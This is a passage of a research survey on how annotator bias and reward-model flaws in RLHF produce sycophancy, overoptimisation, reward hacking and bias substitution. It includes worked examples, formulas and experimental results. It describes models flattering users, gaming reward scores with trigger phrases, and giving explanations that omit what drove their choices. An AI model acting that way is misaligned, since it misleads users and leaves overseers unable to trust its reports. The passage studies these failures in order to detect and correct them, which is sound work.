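Bias is harder to detect in the annotator who likes the warmer reply, because reply A really is clearer. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects human preferences about how AI agents handle private information, uses a language model to audit annotators' explanations. The model rates each explanation's quality and checks whether it supports the recorded choice and whether its claims have a basis. "Clearer and more engaging" would probably pass this audit. "Friendlier, although it is wrong" would be far more useful, because developers could then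 discard the label.

Requiring evidence helps only if it leads the annotator to look something up. An annotator who already favours A could write that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies during the year, which is true and easy to check but does not support A. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. The astronomer can do that here, but may also be biased towards a warm reply, and many questions of opinion have no comparable expert.

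When the annotator chooses B, much of the benefit may come from the corrected label itself. To measure what the rationales add, researchers would need to train one model on the corrected labels and another on the same labels plus the rationales.

False reasons could sometimes even reduce the bias. Suppose that annotators choose the agreeing response in 60% of pairs, purely because it agrees, but always cite clarity, and that training forces the reward model to judge by clarity alone. If the agreeing response is clearer in half of the pairs, the clearer response wins 50% of the time, and the model learns no preference from these labels. If the agreeing response is clearer in 80% of pairs, the clearer response wins 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). The model then learns to favour clarity, so it scores the agreeing response higher in 80% of pairs, compared with the annotators' 60%. This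 second case may be more realistic, because corrections often take more explaining than agreement does. Most of the classifier methods, however, did not force a model to use only the stated reasons.

### Asking for reasons before the choice

People may choose more carefully when they know they will have to justify their choice. An annotator who has to cite evidence about the seasons may discover the user's error and switch to B. Asking for a reason would then improve the label even if nobody trains on the reason. Wu recommends such procedures, in which annotators state their criteria before choosing.

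There is little direct evidence that asking annotators to explain their choices makes preference labels less sycophantic. In Community Alignment, the dataset with the weakest preference for agreement, annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). This is only weak evidence that giving reasons helps, because the datasets also differ in other ways. A better test would randomly assign annotators to give reasons or not, then compare how often each group preferred the agreeing response.

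Explaining a choice afterwards may instead reinforce it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the experiment with faces in Singapore, where participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps as they happened. When participants had to explain a choice, their preferences shifted towards the face they believed they had chosen, whether or not they had picked it. The shift appeared within minutes but did not last for days or weeks. An annotator who has just explained a biased choice might therefore be more likely to repeat it during the same session.

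### Labels from the person who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people give the most sycophantic labels when they judge responses to their own prompts, because they still hold any misconception the prompt was based on. An independent annotator is likely to share that misconception only if it is common.

Suppose people who hold the belief stated in a prompt prefer the agreeing response 80% of the time, and other people prefer it 40% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts label the responses, the agreeing response wins 80% of comparisons. If independent annotators label them instead, it wins 52% when 30% of the annotators hold the belief and 68% when 70% do. Using independent annotators therefore helps less with common misconceptions. It also doesn't correct for annotators who like a supportive reply without sharing the belief.

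Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a second pattern that fits it, in addition to Chatbot Arena's votes on invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where prompts' authors voted, the margin in favour of the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 percentage points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in hh-rlhf it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This contrast is also only suggestive. A direct test would ask each prompt's author and independent annotators to judge the same pairs of responses and say what they believe about the claim.

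The result would also indicate how useful rationales could be. A fact-checker can refute an annotator's sincere mistake, but not a reason such as "clearer", which may be true of the response even if it isn't why the annotator chose it.

### Finding biased labels without asking why

Developers can also look for biased labels without relying on annotators' reasons. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this idea to reward models. They used a small validation set of trusted preference pairs and estimated how each training pair $d$ affected the model's loss on that set:

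$$I(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d).$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on the training pair, $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the total loss on the trusted pairs, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the rate at which each loss changes with the model's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. If $I(d)$ is positive, giving the pair more weight would make the model fit the trusted pairs worse, so the pair's label is suspect.

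To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf and switched 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. Their trusted set contained 171 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and not sycophantic. The method scored a randomly chosen switched pair as more suspect than a randomly chosen unswitched one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For planted length bias, the figure was 80%.

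Because few labels were wrong, most flagged pairs could still be false alarms. For example, a detector of roughly this quality might catch 31% of the switched labels while flagging 10% of the others. It would flag about 1,600 pairs, and only about 190 of them would have switched labels.

The method also found errors in real labels, at least for length. Human annotators examined the 100 pairs that looked most suspect for length bias and judged 47 of them mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs.

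Influence functions need no rationales from annotators, but they do need a validation set with labels that developers can trust. In one experiment, as few as 50 pairs were enough. If the people who assembled that set also favoured responses that agree with the user, the method would tend to flag annotators who preferred responses that correct the user. Independent experts may be most useful here, because they would need to label only this small set and review the flagged pairs.

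### Rationales written by machines

A language model can write a rationale for every pair at little cost, and it has no reputation to protect. But its explanation may not match what determined its choice either. Wu asked 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to choose between two responses and then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their own explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only its choice and no explanation. The typical model was also sycophantic as a judge, switching its choice 91.4% of the time when Wu instead told it that the other response was much better.

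*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines a similar gap by inserting text into a model's reasoning and asking the model to explain the resulting output. The explanations tended to omit the inserted text's influence. Asking for a rationale can also change a model's answer, as *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found in an experiment about affordable housing. A machine-written rationale may therefore describe a choice that the model would not have made if it hadn't been asked to explain itself.

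Machine-written reasons can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each of 20 such sets of criteria, and on a set for each value's opposite. The models trained on the original criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions.

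Showing annotators a model's rationales can pass its bias on to them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), GPT-4o's arguments for and against an answer changed how plausible people rated it. *PrivacyAlign* guards against this by showing its AI-generated comparison only after annotators submit their own choice and explanation.

One advantage of machines is that developers can easily hide the user's belief from them. Developers could ask a model whether the Earth's distance from the Sun causes summer, without mentioning the user, and check both responses against its answer. A model that has learned the same misconception would still get the answer wrong, but not because it was deferring to the user.

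## What optimisation against a reward model changes

Premise 3 is that nobody has selected the trained model's inputs for the score it gives them. This is usually true of a bird classifier, and of a reward model being tested on stored preference pairs. It stops being true when developers use the reward model to train a policy or to pick the best of many responses, because both procedures favour responses that the model scores highly. A mistake that affects few responses in a test set can then affect most of the responses users see.

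### How training reweights responses

The RLHF objective rewards a policy for high scores and penalises drift from the reference model. The policy that satisfies it best is

$$\pi_s(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,s\,r(x,y)}}{Z_s(x)}.$$

Here $s$ is the optimisation strength, 1 divided by the weight of the drift penalty, and $Z_s(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The symbol β has opposite meanings in different papers. Lamparth and colleagues use it for the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimisation, while Shapira and colleagues use it for the optimisation strength itself.

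The formula multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{s r}$. If one response scores one unit higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^s$, which is about 2.7 at strength 1 and about 20 at strength 3. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling the strength.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's responses to a prompt agree with the user's false belief and the rest correct it. The reward model gives each agreeing response one extra unit of reward and otherwise scores all the responses equally. The odds of agreement start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. At optimisation strength 1, they become 0.25 × 2.72, or 0.68, so about 40% of responses agree. At strength 3, with the same bias in the reward model, the odds become about 5, and 83% of responses agree.

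Suppose a bird classifier mislabels every photograph with a certain kind of reflection in the water, and 20% of photographs have one. It gets 20% of photographs wrong however many it processes and however confident it is in its mistakes. That share would rise to 83% only if someone searched for photographs that it mislabels.

| Share affected | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
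| Agreeing responses, 20% at the start | 20% | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| Agreeing responses, 1% at the start | 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% |
| Photographs that fool the classifier | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the policy hardly changes if it almost never agreed with the false belief before optimisation. This protection is limited, since strong optimisation can raise the share of agreeing responses from 1% to 60% (second row). A test on ordinary responses might also reveal little of the problem. If testers drew random pairs of responses from the original policy in that row, only about 2% of the pairs would contain one agreeing response and one correction. The reward model would err only on those pairs, so it could look 98% accurate.

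These figures are for the exact optimum. Real training usually stops well before reaching it, and the policy can only approximate the ideal probabilities, so actual shifts may be smaller.

### Keeping the best of N responses

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect, except that it uses only the ranking of the responses. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies the probability of that response by

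$$N\,u^{N-1}.$$

With 16 samples, a response at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely. A response in the middle becomes only about 0.0005 times as likely.

In the example with 20% agreement, every agreeing response outranks every correction. Best-of-N therefore returns an agreeing response whenever it samples one, which happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with 16. A bonus of 0.01 would have the same effect as a bonus of one unit, since either would produce this ranking. In practice, responses also differ in other ways that affect their scores, so a small bonus would change the winner less often than a large one.

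### Which way sycophancy moves

Optimisation can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Shapira and colleagues prove that training with strength $s$ makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when the average of $e^{s r}$, where $r$ is the reward, is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections. When optimisation is weak, this usually depends on which group has the higher average reward. As optimisation gets stronger, the few highest-scoring responses matter more.

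The direction can therefore reverse as optimisation gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. Suppose 5% of the corrections explain the mistake so well that they score 3. The average correction scores 0.15, so agreement has the higher average reward. If 20% of responses agree at the start, the share rises to 26% at strength 1 but drops to about 1% at strength 3, because the excellent corrections now make up most of the responses. A few unusually persuasive agreeing responses could have the opposite effect. Developers who measure only the average gap could predict the wrong direction.

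Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test whether the average gap is still a useful guide. They split their factual questions from users with mistaken beliefs into those where agreeing with the user had the higher average reward and those where correcting the user did. For each question, they then sampled new responses from a different language model, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and counted how often the kept responses agreed with the user.

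As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the gap was measured on one model's responses and tested on another's. It is weaker evidence of why the reward model favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, one asking for support and the other for accuracy, so some of the gap may reflect tone. The reward models were also small by current standards, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

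Agreement had the higher average reward on only a minority of the prompts, so optimisation should have made the policy more accurate on most of them. This helps reconcile the theory with Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training raised sycophancy in fewer than half of their comparisons. A policy's overall sycophancy depends on how often it already agrees and on how the increases on some prompts compare with the decreases on others.

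### When a higher score means a worse response

Researchers measured how optimisation affects overall quality before they examined sycophancy in this way. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation increased, the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell, an effect they called overoptimisation.

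They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the change in true reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The true reward peaks when $d$ is $a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of $d$ inside the brackets.

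Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Penalising drift from the starting policy had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, and did not raise the true score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. A drift penalty can therefore limit the damage from a bias, but in these experiments it did not steer the policy towards real quality and away from the reward model's mistakes.

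Random errors alone need not make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra unit of score brings half a unit of true reward on average, so more optimisation still helps. The decline in the experiments therefore required another kind of error. Length bias and sycophancy are obvious candidates, because they raise the scores of whole classes of responses that a policy can learn to produce.

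Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, where adding a length correction did not help and may have made the problem worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. On hard medical questions, the score being optimised climbed to 72%, while the gold score, a stand-in for true quality, peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined.

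*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall in true quality as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. But not every imperfect reward model causes this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-N can do no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise steadily, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

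Developers can also change the selection rule. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-N drew more samples. Accuracy kept rising when the rule discounted uncertain rewards, a principle known in reinforcement learning as pessimism.

More preference data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the annotators. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose the best number of samples for each, up to 8,192. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

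$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the experimental results well, although one based on $\log M$ often fitted almost as well.

This is also a favourable case, because the labels came from the same scores that defined the true reward. In the noisy version of the experiment, about a third of the labels were wrong, but the errors were random. When annotators share a preference for agreement, more comparisons repeat the bias, and the gain in true quality could be even smaller.

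### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If a policy can raise its score in several illegitimate ways, blocking one may lead it to use another more. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can happen even if the correction doesn't change the reward model's other biases.

For example, suppose a policy's responses are either long or short, and either hedged or confident. Hedging adds words, so 40% of responses are long and hedged, 40% are short and confident, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Half the responses are therefore confident. The reward model adds one unit for length and one for confidence, although neither makes a response better.

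At strength 1, optimisation raises the share of confident responses from 50% to 61%. If developers remove the bonus for length and optimise the original policy again, the share rises to 73%. The length bonus favoured hedged responses because they were usually longer, which partly offset the bonus for confidence. If all four combinations of length and confidence had been equally common, the share would have reached 73% with or without the length bonus.

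Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the responses, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each.

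| Average over four seeds | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free answers | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But the policies with the largest penalty gave many more wrong answers to trivia questions and were slightly more confident. Their stated confidence also became less accurate at predicting which answers were right. Policies trained without the penalty did about as well as the original model on trivia and confidence, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

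Most of the overconfidence came from a 15-percentage-point drop in accuracy, while stated confidence rose by four points. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which takes words and tends to score poorly with reward models anyway. They did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the policies had started refusing to answer. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can harm an unrelated ability, but it is weaker evidence that the optimisation pressure moved to confidence in particular. It used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the estimate of 41% has a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

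Other evidence suggests the new fault varies from case to case. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals.

Correcting for length could also affect sycophancy, because the two are linked in language models' responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post, so favouring short responses might also favour endorsement. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which policies that learned to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became worse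 on both. In that case, reducing one bias might reduce the other. Because the effect could go either way, developers have to measure both biases after training.

### Why fixed test data cannot rule this out

In the example of hedged and confident responses, a developer could test the corrected reward model on a stored set of responses. The test would correctly show that the scores no longer depend on length and that the preference for confidence is unchanged. But the developer could not tell from these results whether training will make confident responses more common, because that depends on which responses the policy produces. The same correction raised the share of confident responses from 61% to 73% for one starting policy and left it at 73% for the other.

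Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data the same. Optimising against the corrected reward model then leads to four different outcomes:

- true quality improves and no other bias changes;
- true quality improves but another bias changes too;
- true quality falls and another bias changes;
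- true quality falls although no other bias changes.

Any score computed from the fixed test data is the same in all four cases. Adding more test questions, measuring more features of the same responses, or knowing the true reward of every test response does not solve the problem.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of a reward model's scores. If a correction halves every score, the model still ranks every pair in the same order, but training with the same drift penalty optimises the policy half as strongly. The policy may then look less biased because the correction weakened optimisation in general, including its useful effects.

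Despite the theorem, accuracy on a fixed test can still be a useful guide to which reward models will work well. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) that trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. However, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

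To distinguish the four outcomes, developers need to optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare the two policies' responses on true quality and on every other bias that concerns them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough if the list of biases is complete. Nobody can be sure that it is, so a good result shows only that none of the measured biases has changed. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting policy.

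They then examined 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with all the necessary measurements. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these was *A Long Way to Go*, in which policies trained on length-balanced data did worse on one dataset. Twelve others reported that true quality improved after optimisation, but measured too few other features to show whether another bias had grown. These twelve include Kim and colleagues' paper on their method of rewriting responses.

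The remaining 13 did not isolate how their correction affected the true quality of an optimised policy. PRISM, from Ye and colleagues, is one of them, although it almost eliminated three correlations on fixed data.

Two of the five failures came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests, in which five reward models each chose the best of 64 responses. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* had nearly eliminated the average correlation between reward and length on pooled data, but its correction improved the choices of only two reward models, worsened those of two and made no clear difference for the fifth. Fein and colleagues' method improved the choices of four and worsened those of one. Most of these differences were small.

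The survey's results mean that a high score on RewardBench, or a correlation close to zero, is weak evidence that a correction will still work once a policy is optimised against the reward model. They do not show that most corrections fail, and a policy that becomes clearly more helpful may be worth having even if it also becomes slightly overconfident.

### What this means for corrections based on explanations

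Explanations could reduce a reward model's bias without removing it. Suppose that in the first example they shrink the bonus for agreement from one unit to a quarter of a unit. At strength 3, the share of agreeing responses would then be 35% instead of 83%. It would return to 83% at strength 12, so developers could optimise four times as hard before reaching the same level of sycophancy. They would benefit if they kept the strength fixed, but may lose that benefit if they use the improved reward model as a reason to optimise harder.

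Retraining on explanations could also cause substitution, in both the reward model and the policy. The length penalty in the GRPO experiment left the reward model unchanged, so only the policy could shift to another fault. If explanations teach the reward model to ignore length but not how to judge content, it can reduce its loss by relying more on confidence, formatting or other features that annotators did not mention. The policy could then exploit a preference that retraining had strengthened.

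This is another reason to prefer specific explanations, such as the one about how long to hold the reset button, over remarks that only dismiss a shortcut. "Length should not matter" rules out one feature but leaves the others open to exploitation. However, a specific explanation protects against other shortcuts only if the score depends on the evidence cited in the explanation.

A policy can learn to exploit the explanations themselves. Suppose a reward model writes a rationale before it scores a response, or gives credit when a response matches the reasons annotators usually cite. A policy could learn to write "here is a thorough, step-by-step answer" because the phrase triggers a favourable rationale, whether or not the answer is thorough.

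*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a similar failure from work by Wahi (2026) on optimising prompts. One change to a prompt raised a score for rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve. No reward model was trained on human explanations in that case, but it shows that a measure of good reasoning can rise sharply without the decisions improving.

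A fair test of explanation supervision therefore has to include optimisation. Researchers would optimise policies at several strengths against reward models trained with and without explanations, then have judges who did not supply the training labels compare the results. If the benefit appears only on stored response pairs, the explanations have improved the reward model's test score without making it safer to optimise against.

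### Classifiers whose inputs adapt

Some classifiers also meet inputs that someone has selected to get a certain output. Spammers reword their messages until a filter lets them through, for example by misspelling the words it looks for. A bank that approves loans partly on the basis of how many credit cards people hold may find that applicants close some accounts before they apply. Researchers study such cases as strategic classification. In a simple model, a person with features $x$ changes them to whichever $x'$ maximises

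$$f(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is the benefit of the classifier's decision and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of making the change. This has the same structure as the RLHF objective, in which a policy gains from reward and pays for drift. Premise 3 fails for these classifiers too, and for the same reason.

Optimisation is useful when the easiest way to raise the score is to make a real improvement, and harmful when it is easier to imitate one. In the bank analogy, an applicant who pays off a debt becomes more likely to repay a new loan. An applicant who closes an unused account changes the bank's evidence without becoming more likely to repay, much as a policy can add padding without improving a response.

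Reward models still face more pressure than most classifiers. A policy in training receives a numerical score for every response it generates, while a spammer may learn only whether a message got through. Training also adjusts all of the policy's responses towards higher scores, whereas most people who send email are not trying to fool the filter. But developers can decide how hard to optimise and stop when quality starts to fall. A bank or an email provider cannot control how hard people try to get past its classifier.

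Substitution also happens in classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. Lamparth and colleagues cite the same work on image classifiers. When researchers corrected for a labelled shortcut, the classifiers relied more on an unlabelled one.

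The harm from a shortcut can spread further in a reward model than in a classifier, because a policy is trained to maximise the reward. If a bird classifier switches from using the background to using the photographer's watermark, the new shortcut causes mistakes only as often as misleading watermarks turn up. But when a reward model switches from favouring length to favouring confidence, the policy can make confident responses far more common than they were in any test set.

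Classifiers and reward models therefore differ in degree, which the strength parameter in the reweighting formula measures. At strength 0, the policy is the reference model and its responses are like ordinary test inputs. As the strength increases, the reward model's mistakes have more influence on the policy's responses. A reward model that only ranks existing responses is much like the bird classifier, while a spam filter under constant attack is more like a reward model in RLHF.

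The experiments on explanation supervision in classifiers all belong at the zero end of this scale. Some of their test sets were deliberately difficult, such as the HANS sentence pairs, but the examples were fixed, and nobody searched for the ones the trained classifier would get most wrong. Even the best results don't show whether a correction learned from explanations would keep working while a policy is being trained to score highly.

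## Experiments that train reward models on explanations

Researchers have begun to train reward models on reasons as well as labels. Most of their experiments test premise 4, that training on an explanation changes what the decision depends on. They provide much less evidence about premise 2, because their labels were either correct by design or treated as the standard. The reasons came from a program in one experiment, from language models in others, and from people in only two of the studies below.

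### Making the score depend on the stated reason

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) worked with simulated robot arms instead of chatbots. Their reward model compares two trajectories (records of what a robot did) and predicts which one a person would prefer. In the main experiment, every scene contained a large cube and a small one, and the preferred trajectory was always the one that handled the larger cube. They planted colour as the shortcut, so in the cube-picking task, for example, the larger cube was always red during training. They then swapped the colours for the test.

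Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory as a vector $h$. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the description of the task into a second vector $t$, and the reward is the product $h\cdot t$. The same language model turns the reason, "the cube is larger", into a third vector $g$. ReCouPLe then splits $h$ into a part that lies along $g$ and a part at right angles to it:

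$$h_{\parallel}=\frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,\qquad h_{\perp}=h-h_{\parallel}.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel}=h_{\parallel}\cdot t$, which the stated reason accounts for, and $r_{\perp}=h_{\perp}\cdot t$, which it does not. For a pair of trajectories $A$ and $B$, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_1\big(r_{\perp}(A)-r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{ratio}}.$$

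The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed from $r_{\parallel}$ alone. The second penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the part of the reward that the reason does not cover. The third limits $r_{\parallel}$ to a set share of the total, so that the model still learns other things about the task. A looser version replaces the second term with one that mainly pushes the difference in $r_{\parallel}$ to be larger than the difference in $r_{\perp}$.

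Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first measured along the direction of the reason, and that $t$ is (1, 1). An ordinary model might represent handling the large red cube as (0.5, 2.5) and handling the small blue one as (0, 0). The rewards are 3 and 0, so the model predicts the right choice with a probability of 0.95. But if the second number tracks redness, swapping the colours gives (0.5, 0) for the large cube and (0, 2.5) for the small one, and the small cube gets the higher reward. In ReCouPLe, the first term of the loss uses only the gap of 0.5 in the first number, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, and the second term adds a penalty proportional to 2.5², or 6.25. Both terms train the model to rely on the first number.

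The table gives accuracy after the colours were swapped, using the strict version of ReCouPLe. The "extra reason loss" is a simpler method that also trains the model to score trajectories on the stated reason but doesn't restrict what the reward can depend on.

| Tasks trained together | Test task | Labels only, one task | Labels only, all tasks | Extra reason loss | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
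| Two | Pick | 54% | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| Two | Place | 83% | 82% | 80% | 94% |
| Four | Pick | 54% | 71% | 70% | 77% |
| Four | Push | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Four | Place | 83% | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| Four | Pull | 87% | 91% | 91% | 86% |

The extra reason loss barely helped, which fits the classifier results where models learned to give reasons as a second skill. ReCouPLe did better on most tasks but made pulling worse. When Hwang and colleagues removed the term that penalises differences in $r_{\perp}$, average accuracy with two tasks fell from 87% to 73%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the score depend only on the stated reason. This is the clearest evidence that premise 4 can hold for a reward model if the training loss enforces it.

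However, the reasons were unusually good. A program supplied them, they were always true, and every pair in this experiment came with the same one. The reason didn't say which cube was larger, so the model had to learn from the pairs what "larger" looked like. It could probably do this because the larger cube was red in picking tasks and blue in placing tasks, which made size the simplest rule that fitted both. Length would be a harder case, because if longer responses win on most kinds of prompt, a model could learn to treat "more thorough" as meaning "longer".

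Two further results are encouraging for preference data, where reasons are expensive and people word them differently. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on picking was still 78%. Using 16 different wordings of the reason raised accuracy on picking from 82% to 87%. ReCouPLe also worked with more than one kind of reason. In a test where the background colour was the shortcut and pairs came with four or five different reasons, accuracy on one pushing task was 37% with labels alone and 79% with the looser version.

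### Planted verbosity in written judgements

A generative reward model writes a comparison of two responses and names the better one, so people can read its reasons, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a generative reward model called Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They sampled several written judgements for each preference pair and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the annotator's label. They used DPO to make judgements with the right verdict more probable than the others. The model wrote all the rationales itself and nobody checked them, so a poor rationale with the right verdict counted as a good example.

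The researchers tested for shortcuts using pairs of mathematical solutions in which the preferred one was correct and the other was wrong. To plant a verbosity shortcut, they had GPT-4o rephrase the correct solution without adding information, then append the rephrased version to the original. To plant a style shortcut, they had GPT-4o rewrite both solutions, always making the wrong one more formal. They varied the share of training pairs that contained a planted shortcut, then tested the models on ordinary pairs and on pairs where the shortcut was reversed, for example by padding the wrong solution.

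When more than 33% of the training pairs had planted verbosity, or more than 20% had planted formatting, Con-J did significantly better on the reversed pairs than a version trained to give verdicts without rationales. On ordinary pairs, the two versions were about equally accurate. A conventional reward model trained on the same biased data also did worse than Con-J. Rationales therefore helped when labels alone would have left the model dependent on the shortcut, which is also when they helped most in classifiers.

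This is closer to length bias than the coloured cubes are, but it covers only padding. The extra words never contained anything useful, and every label was right, so premise 1 and the first half of premise 2 held by design. The rationales also contained no information from annotators. The benefit may have come from making the model compare the solutions in words. If so, human reasons might or might not add to it.

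GPT-4o rated Con-J's rationales as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts as the number of training judgements grew from 2,000 to 50,000. In one problem, soldiers had built 350 metres of a 2,000-metre line on each of three days and had two days left to finish it. Con-J chose the solution with the right answer, 475 metres a day, over one that gave 700 because of a subtraction mistake. But its rationale called the wrong solution "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the mistake. Ye, Li and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the rationales because the labels supervised only the verdicts.

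### Human reasons as a training target

HelpSteer3 is a set of human comparisons in which annotators explained their choices. It covers general conversation, code, science and several languages, and a pair can have comments from three annotators. Two teams at Alibaba used it to train generative reward models, because a model that guesses between two responses is right half the time, and training on labels alone rewards those correct guesses however poor the critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with the annotators'. They found that 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model from 2025, came with a critique that did not match, compared with 44% for one small reward model. In mathematics, by contrast, models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

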